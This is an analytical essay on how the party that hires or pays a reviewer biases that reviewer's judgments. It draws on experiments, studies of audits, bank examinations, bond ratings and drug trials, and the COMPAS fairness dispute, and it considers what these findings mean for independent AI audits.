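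The agents knew that their roles had affected their figures, but they underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought the role had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. The result fits unconscious bias better than deliberate exaggeration, because agents who were exaggerating on purpose should have stopped when they were paid for accuracy, although the reward was only $3.

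Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some earned more when the client got a better price, and some received a small fee plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards. Pay had no detectable effect on the bias in private valuations. This is weak evidence against the theory that reviewers slant their judgments to win future fees, because each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents and $10 is a poor stand-in for a major audit contract. The chance of a later award did change what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents who could receive one simply endorsed the client's valuation, compared with about half of the others. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have made the valuation more extreme.

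In another run with 112 people, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The gap in private valuations was still $5.2 million. Agents who had chatted with their clients were no more biased than those who had only exchanged paperwork. Those who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Reviewers who know whose side they are on may therefore remain considerably biased even without financial or personal ties to that side.

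Most of these participants were in their twenties, and few are likely to have valued a company before. Moore and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five accounting problems that US rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the paper reports that difference as non-significant (p = 0.081). The test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.046, so either the statistic or the reported p-value must be wrong.

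The gap in approvals is about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 and 1.0 for the private valuations in the two experiments with agents. Professional training may have reduced the auditors' bias. The contrast between their roles was also weaker, because an investor presumably wants an accurate valuation rather than a low one. These auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

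### Two ways of scoring an offender

The experiment most like a professional compliance review is by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders. Three weeks later, 108 of the trainees returned to score case files for a lawyer, at $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, which draws on interviews with the researchers, the lawyer told half the experts that he was with the prosecution and half that he was with the defence, gave each a 15-minute talk to match, and left. Only four people guessed that they were being deceived. Everyone scored the same three offenders, and some scored a fourth.

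Evaluators using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) judge personality traits, such as whether the offender is superficially charming. Those using the Static-99R add up points under fixed rules, mostly for facts on record. On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The usual cutoff for considering an offender dangerous is 30, so an offender whom defence experts scored at 28 would, on average, score above it with prosecution experts. The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary error would produce less than 3% of the time.

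Scores on the Static-99R also favored the side that had hired the expert, but less strongly. The prosecution's score was more than two standard errors higher in 18 to 20% of pairs. A blog post on the study, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), reports that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. Fixed rules seem to have reduced the effect without removing it, but the study compared only two tools, and they differ in more than how much judgment they require.

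The largest gap that Murrie and colleagues found between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, and a lower one the other 27%. Who hired an expert is therefore a poor guide to any single opinion.

The experts gave scores rather than verdicts, so different decision thresholds cannot explain the gap. Some may have deliberately shaded their scores, since the lawyer had hinted at further work if the consultation went well. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether one side's scores shifted or both did. When the researchers later sent participants their results, most still thought the problem lay with someone else. According to Pacific Standard, public-sector experts suspected private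 practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Experts who agree on a score still have to explain it to a court. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that how they reported Static-99R results varied with the side they usually worked for. The experts had not been assigned to a side, so lawyers may have picked the ones whose reporting habits suited them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* raises the same objection to field studies of experts in general.

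### Weaker results

Experiments do not always produce the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse under German practice. The request came from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Credibility ratings averaged about 20 out of 100 for the defence, 27 for the victim's lawyer and 28 for the court, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). The side did affect which evidence participants called most important (p = 0.047), with the defence's reviewers choosing more of the evidence against the allegation. The two p-values are too close to justify accepting one result and dismissing the other.

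Participants in all three groups gave low ratings, perhaps because German experts must rule out every alternative explanation before they call a statement credible. Such a strong default leaves less room for a reviewer's position to affect the rating. Two earlier research teams had tried to create allegiance with one shared set of letters from the prosecution and the defence, and Otzipka and Volbert report that only one team succeeded. In all of these experiments the letters argued the client's case, so participants did not all see exactly the same material, and the argument may have influenced them more than the affiliation did. The lawyer's talk in the experiment by Murrie and colleagues raises the same doubt, although real clients also argue their case.

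Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used a structured method borrowed from intelligence analysis. They listed the relevant evidence, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each possible explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no detectable difference. Of the 31 defence reviewers who used it, 26 named only evidence against the allegation as most important. The Static-99R specifies which facts count, whereas this method let participants choose the evidence, and their choices varied with their side.

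Experience and good intentions do not reliably help either. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only participants with extensive experience of their assigned role were over-optimistic about the outcome. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They favoured their own side despite instructions to be fair and objective. More demanding exercises have sometimes worked. Spamann cites an experiment by Schweizer in which the bias disappeared when people estimated each part of a probability calculation separately and then saw the result.

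### Which AI judgments leave room for bias

These experiments concerned accidents, insider trading, company accounts and criminal cases, so they apply to AI reviews only by analogy. The closest AI equivalent of the Static-99R is a measurement whose rules specify the data, the formula and the groups, such as the number of days since the last audit, or how often a chatbot refuses a fixed list of requests, as counted by a program. New York's impact ratio comes close, except that the auditor may leave out small groups. The equivalent of the PCL-R is a rating that requires interpretation, such as how serious a failure is, whether a chatbot's reply was manipulative, or whether a company has reduced a risk enough.

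AI reviewers probably have less to guide them on such questions than users of the PCL-R do. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Kalkar and colleagues write that methods for evaluating AI are still maturing, and that US states and the federal government have not fully established or harmonised the criteria that independent verification organisations (licensed bodies that check AI systems) would apply. If looser rules leave more room for allegiance, the effect on AI reviews could be larger than the one Murrie and colleagues found, though their data don't show how much larger.

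A review that uses a form is not necessarily structured. A risk register, for example, is a table of the dangers a system poses and the measures against them. If reviewers choose which dangers to enter, they have the same freedom the German participants had with their evidence. To get the benefit of fixed rules, a regulator would have to specify the entries as well as the columns, but a fixed list will miss dangers that nobody thought of when writing it.

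When reviewers learn which side they are on may also matter. In-house lawyers know before they start a review, and so do most hired auditors. An outside reviewer could write down a first estimate before learning who commissioned the review, as some players in the motorcycle case did. The weak replication suggests that the benefit may be modest, but this step would take little effort.

Most of the participants described so far received a finished file, whereas AI reviewers often choose which tests to run. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which mock detectives questioned suspects about a theft. The researchers told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Outsiders who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, and 30% when the detective had expected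 innocence (p < 0.08). The evidence is weak, and the detectives were given expectations rather than assigned sides. But it suggests that a biased investigator can mislead a neutral judge, and an AI developer's own testers might do the same to an outside reviewer who works from their results.

A direct test on AI reviewers would not be hard to design. Researchers could give practising auditors the same technical file and tell each one, at random, that the developer, a regulator or a group of rejected job applicants had hired them. Each auditor would give a verdict and a probability that the system breaks the rule, to help distinguish differences in how they read the evidence from differences in their thresholds for finding a violation. Asking for a private estimate and rewarding accuracy, as Moore and colleagues did, would help show whether the auditors believed their own figures.

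## Evidence from fields where the payer or the inspector changed

Participants in an experiment rarely risk losing a client, so researchers have studied working reviewers in cases where the payer or the inspector changed while the thing under review stayed much the same. The best evidence comes from studies of factory pollution, banks, corporate bonds and drug trials.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

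Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. The report goes to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) calls these auditors third-party, but in AI auditing terms they are second parties.

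The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the Board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to do. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported. The Board distrusted the reports and barely read them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board ignored the results, but they lost.

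Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to change the arrangement for 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

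Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the ordinary factories without warning the auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary factories were within the limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

| | Ordinary factories | Reformed factories |
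|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, colleges | about 56% | about 62% |

The colleges' readings did not bunch below the limit, as they would have if factories had tuned their equipment to finish just inside it or officials had set the limit where most factories already were. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance while the colleges came unannounced, so some factories may have cleaned up for the auditor. That could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but it is unlikely to have put three-quarters of factories in one narrow band. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, which suggests that some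 auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

The reform cut the excess of "compliant" readings from 29 percentage points to about 5, a fall of 81%. About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this, the fall was 19 points instead of 23. Their detailed results indicate that the reform closed 50% to 70% of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges', not that auditors in the reformed group reported pollution 50% to 70% higher than the others did, as they write in their introduction.

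In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one. Factories' choice of lenient auditors doesn't explain this gap, because those auditors would have been lenient under both systems. Unconscious bias doesn't explain much either, since it is hard to invent a chimney reading without noticing. The misreporting in Gujarat looks more like the deliberate corruption that Moore and colleagues considered exceptional among accountants.

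The factories responded to the more accurate reports. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it, to 0.11. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories had the most reason to cut pollution, because the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory was over ten times the limit, compared with fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times over the limit.

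The experiment cannot show which part of the reform made auditors more honest, because every factory in the reformed group got all of it. Auditors may have changed because factories could no longer dismiss them, because their fees now covered the cost of sampling, or because a college might check their figures. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked them, and an assigned auditor could not have afforded the samples on the old fee.

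Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts of the reform. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary ones. But the researchers also showed each auditor how the scoring formula applied to their own first-year readings, which may also have contributed to the rise. At ordinary factories, where the client still chose and paid the auditor, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their readings had recently been checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, surprise checks can improve audits without a change in who pays.

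### Two regulators for the same bank

Public inspectors don't compete for clients, but they still answer to somebody. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), depending on the bank. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared state and federal ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

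Federal supervisors rated banks more harshly than state supervisors did, by about a third of the amount a bank's rating typically varied over time. They issued 62% of all downgrades and state supervisors 38%. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as "almost twice as frequently", though the ratio is about 1.6. Federal supervisors issued 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, more than twice the states' share. State supervisors issued 55% of the upgrades, so ratings tended to worsen after a federal visit and partly recover after a state one.

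Most examinations left the rating unchanged. The average rating was 0.07 points worse after a first federal examination, and the state examination that followed reversed about 0.05 points of that. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Similarly, opposing forensic experts differed most on the less structured tool.

Banks may look worse under a harsher examiner simply because the examiner finds more. Banks reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital under federal supervision. Some of these figures began to shift in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks prepared for them. If so, the true difference in strictness is probably larger than the ratings show.

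Agarwal and colleagues argue that state examiners were too lenient, since the gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. They also found that a bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had previously rated it more harshly than state examiners had. This is not fully independent evidence, because supervisors themselves assign the rating of 4 or 5 that defines a problem bank. Bank failures are better evidence, but states with fragile banks may differ in other ways, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leniency caused the failures.

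Their preferred explanation is that state supervisors care more about the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider. A harsh rating in a recession may reduce local lending and employment, which state officials will hear about, while much of the cost of a failed bank falls on the national deposit insurance fund. The FDIC runs that fund, so it has a reason to be strict. But the Federal Reserve, which does not run it, issued 73% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states, compared with 60% for the FDIC, so protecting the fund cannot be the whole reason.

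States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, also gave ratings closer to the federal ones. In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but in the later version they found no support for corruption or for the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might hire them. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter. The researchers take such moves as a sign of able examiners. That reading is plausible, but it means the departure rate reflects both skill and the temptation to please future employers, so a strong effect of skill could hide a weaker effect of temptation.

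State supervisors also get part of their funding from fees that the banks they examine pay in proportion to their assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. The gap in ratings was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger. State supervisors may be reluctant to lose a large payer, especially since a bank can switch to a national charter, but the other explanations fit equally well because large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

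### When bond issuers began to pay

In July 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, and afterwards they rose to the same level.

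The average rise in S&P's ratings was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) add in the published article that the rise occurred only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

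Higher ratings may also have been better informed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers share more private information with an agency when they have a contract with it. After the agencies switched to issuer-pay, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. This does not quite refute Jiang and colleagues, since an agency could get better at ranking bonds and still rate all of them slightly too high. In DeAngelo's terms, taking the issuer's money may have made an agency more likely to discover a problem but less likely to report it.

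Moody's later went public, in 2000, which changed its owners but not who paid for its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that its ratings then became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, particularly for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on differences within a single agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did.

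Having investors pay for ratings again would not make raters neutral. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which raters leaned towards the position of their investor clients, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. S&P's ratings before 1974 may therefore have been somewhat too low, in which case part of the later rise was a correction.

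### Drug trials and their conclusions

Medical researchers have measured how often studies favour the company that paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

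Those two ratios are too close to show that sponsors affect conclusions more than results. A more direct comparison found that conclusions agreed with a study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), though that figure is based on only six papers. Standard checks of method did not expose the problem, because sponsored studies were no worse on most of them and were better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment).

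*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. This accounts for the possibility that companies sponsor trials of better drugs or choose weak competitors to test them against. Across the dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. With other funding, Effexor did better in one of three trials.

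Oostrom attributes most of the effect to which trials were published. Manufacturers were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and adding unpublished trials to the data shrank the difference. Observable features such as dosage, length and the patients' age explained little of it. Many of the individual trials may therefore have been sound, with the bias arising from the choice of which ones to publish, much as a client might choose among honest auditors' opinions. From 2005 a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials whose sponsors had not registered them in advance. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that, though other disclosure norms changed in the same period.

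Financial conflicts may affect the wording of conclusions as well as which studies get published. Systematic reviewers work from existing studies, so they have less control over the data but still word the conclusion. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* found that reviews with financial conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those without (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). It found no clear difference in their results, but that comparison relied on two small studies. Conflicted reviews also tended to use weaker methods, so wording may not be the only cause of the favourable conclusions.

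The pattern persists in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The first group was therefore about 1.15 times as likely to be favourable. The paper expresses this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which can be misread as a threefold difference in likelihood. Doctors may cite successful trials more, which would raise both percentages.

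### Examiners who work inside the bank

Some regulators station inspectors inside the companies they oversee, such as large banks and nuclear plants. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic compared staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR who work inside Anthropic to resident bank examiners. Resident examiners see more than visiting ones do, but they also work alongside the people they judge.

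The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, started its resident examiner programme in the 1990s to watch bank managers closely, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. In 2013 it asked a team made up mostly of current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. The Fiscal Times' *Key U.S. Regulator Too Cozy with Big Banks* (2013) quotes the team's warning that examiners could "get stale and become too familiar with the mid-management". The team acknowledged that being based at a bank made it easier to reach managers and records, but wanted most resident examiners to move to shared OCC offices. In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC promised only to reduce the number of examiners on site over time.

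The team knew the work well but spent only nine days on site, and OCC (2013) notes that the exercise allowed no in-depth analysis of any particular area. The team's warning is expert opinion about a risk, not a measurement of leniency. A follow-up review, OCC (2016), judged the supervision of large and midsize banks more effective than three years earlier. The agency had changed several things by then, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of moving examiners out.

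The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the OCC managed the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. *Large Bank Supervision* made nine recommendations, including better records of supervisory decisions and checks for conflicts of interest. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three. This response is consistent with capture, but a sound agency might also respond this way if it thought the GAO was wrong.

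Measuring the effect of residence would require resident and visiting examiners to take turns rating the same banks, much as state and federal supervisors do under their rotation. The study of that rotation cannot measure this effect because it covered mostly small banks, and although it found that experienced examiners were stricter, years in the job are different from years at one bank.

### Applying these methods to AI

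Because the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same instruments as Gujarat's auditors, they could show that the auditors were wrong. Some AI requirements allow a similar check. A second team can recompute an impact ratio from the same records or rerun an automated test. For a rerun, the developer would have to keep the tested version available, since an updated model might produce a different number even if the original result was reported honestly.

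Many other AI requirements have no agreed way to measure compliance, so a second verdict is just another opinion. Paying the first reviewer for agreeing with the second, as Gujarat paid its auditors for matching the colleges, would reward guessing what the second reviewer thinks. Bank and bond ratings also depend partly on judgment, but banks fail and bonds default often enough to test the ratings eventually. A hiring tool's mistakes are seldom discovered, and the worst accidents that AI safety reviews are meant to prevent may be too rare to test reviewers' predictions.

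If two kinds of reviewer took turns assessing the same systems, a consistent gap between their findings would show that position matters, even without an independent measurement, though it would not show who is right. There may be enough hiring tools for such a study, but there are too few frontier developers, and their models change between reviews. Researchers could also check whether results in published audits cluster just above a threshold, such as an impact ratio of 0.8. As in Gujarat, they would have to re-measure to learn whether auditors were misreporting the figures or vendors were tuning their tools to pass.

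Advance registration would probably be the easiest practice to apply to AI. A developer or its evaluator would publicly list the planned tests before running them, so that readers could see which results were never published. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them. For AI, a regulator or a large customer would have to enforce it by refusing to rely on unregistered tests.

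Random assignment with pooled payment, which some people also propose for AI audits, needs a supply of interchangeable reviewers. In Gujarat, 42 certified audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, all measuring the same few pollutants. Where a reviewer needs a long time to learn a client's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Longer assignments would suit complex AI systems but give reviewer and developer more time to grow close. Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories that filed audits. New York City has enforced its hiring law far more weakly, so more honest bias audits there might not change the tools much.

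## AI systems judged by several parties

Nobody has yet made reviewers take turns assessing the same AI systems, as bank supervisors in the United States do with banks, but people with very different interests have publicly judged a few systems. These cases can show at which of the six steps of an assessment the disagreement began, but they can't isolate the effect of a reviewer's position, because the reviewers also differed in training, data and access.

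### A risk score and two definitions of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives each a score from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters at ProPublica, a news organisation, tested the tool in Broward County, Florida. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, and treated medium and high scores as "higher risk".

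Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its labels were equally predictive for Black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with one. ProPublica quotes the company as saying that the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

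Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could find support in the same data. Northpointe's standard was predictive parity, under which a higher-risk label has to be right equally often in each group. The reporters' standard was error rate balance, which requires equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of misses. Four quantities connect the two standards. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of higher-risk labels that turn out to be right, FNR the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label. Then

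FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any tool. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their FPRs must differ. In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The first two columns of this table use the real counts, and the last two rework the figures for white defendants.

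| | Black defendants | White defendants | White defendants, with the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants | White defendants, with the same FPR and FNR as Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 | 966 | 966 |
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 | 1,488 | 1,488 |
| Higher-risk label, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 | 696 | 696 |
| Higher-risk label, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 | 409 | 667 |
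| Higher-risk labels that were right (PPV) | 63% | 59% | 63% | 51% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label (FPR) | 45% | 23% | 27% | 45% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label (FNR) | 28% | 48% | 28% | 28% |

In the third column, the label is equally reliable for white and Black defendants and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, yet white defendants who do not reoffend still get far fewer false alarms. In the fourth column, both error rates are the same for the two groups, but the label is right only 51% of the time for white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same label differently because of their race.

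Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and so on for every score in each group. The average score in a group must then equal its reoffending rate, *p*. If non-reoffenders have an average score of *x* and reoffenders an average score of *y*, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

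*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

Two groups with different values of *p* can have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which would mean perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' reoffending rates are nearly equal. The same limits apply to human judges who estimate risk.

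*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both Northpointe and ProPublica were right. Their arithmetic was correct, but each also chose the standard that mattered most to the people it had in mind. Northpointe's customers want to know what a score implies about a defendant, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway. Andrew Gelman, a statistician whom ProPublica consulted, said the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

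The two standards are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the shares of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher risk. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so ProPublica reversed the direction of the difference.

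### Other verdicts on COMPAS

Northpointe soon had support from outside the company. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the reporters' data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). Flores worked at a state university, Bechtel at a nonprofit institute and Lowenkamp at the office that administers the US federal courts. They applied professional standards for educational and psychological tests, which treat a test as biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, and found no evidence of racial bias. Rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. The vendor, now called Equivant, cites the article in its *Response to ProPublica* as a refutation of the reporters' claims.

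The article says its authors were not advocating for COMPAS, but they had another stake in the dispute. They hoped risk assessment would help reduce imprisonment in the United States and feared the news story would stall reform. Lowenkamp had also co-written a study that cleared the federal courts' own risk tool of racial bias. A reader who checked only for payment from Northpointe would miss these interests, though they don't make the statistics wrong.

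Flores and colleagues made some strong criticisms. They rightly said the reporters had weak evidence for a racial difference in how well the score worked, since the result had a p-value of 0.058 in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They were less convincing when they argued that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, and that testing it on people awaiting trial was enough to discredit the reporters' study. Their own reanalysis used the same people awaiting trial, so the objection would discredit that too. The argument works better against Broward County, which used the scores for people awaiting trial, but Flores and colleagues chose not to address the county's decision.

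They also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. When they counted only scores of 8 to 10, false alarms fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio rose from about two to about three. A defender could cite the smaller gap and a critic the larger ratio. Chouldechova adds that the higher cut-off misses most reoffenders in both groups, which fits badly with estimates that missing a reoffender does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. Defendants, who are harmed by false alarms, might not accept those estimates.

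The parties differed much less about overall accuracy. One common measure is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Northpointe, the vendor, had put a similar measure at 68%. The reporters put it at 64% to 66%, and Flores and colleagues gave the highest figure, 71%, though the methods varied slightly.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the reporters' dataset had raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the rates of false alarms and misses, so the reporters' main finding held. But it inflated the share of higher-risk labels that were correct, the figure Northpointe relied on. Other researchers could find the mistake because the reporters had published their data, whereas Northpointe kept its formula secret.

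All these reviewers counted rearrests as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in measured reoffending rates comes from policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how many crimes Black defendants commit. Arrest records can't show how large this effect is, but both proofs hold whatever its size.

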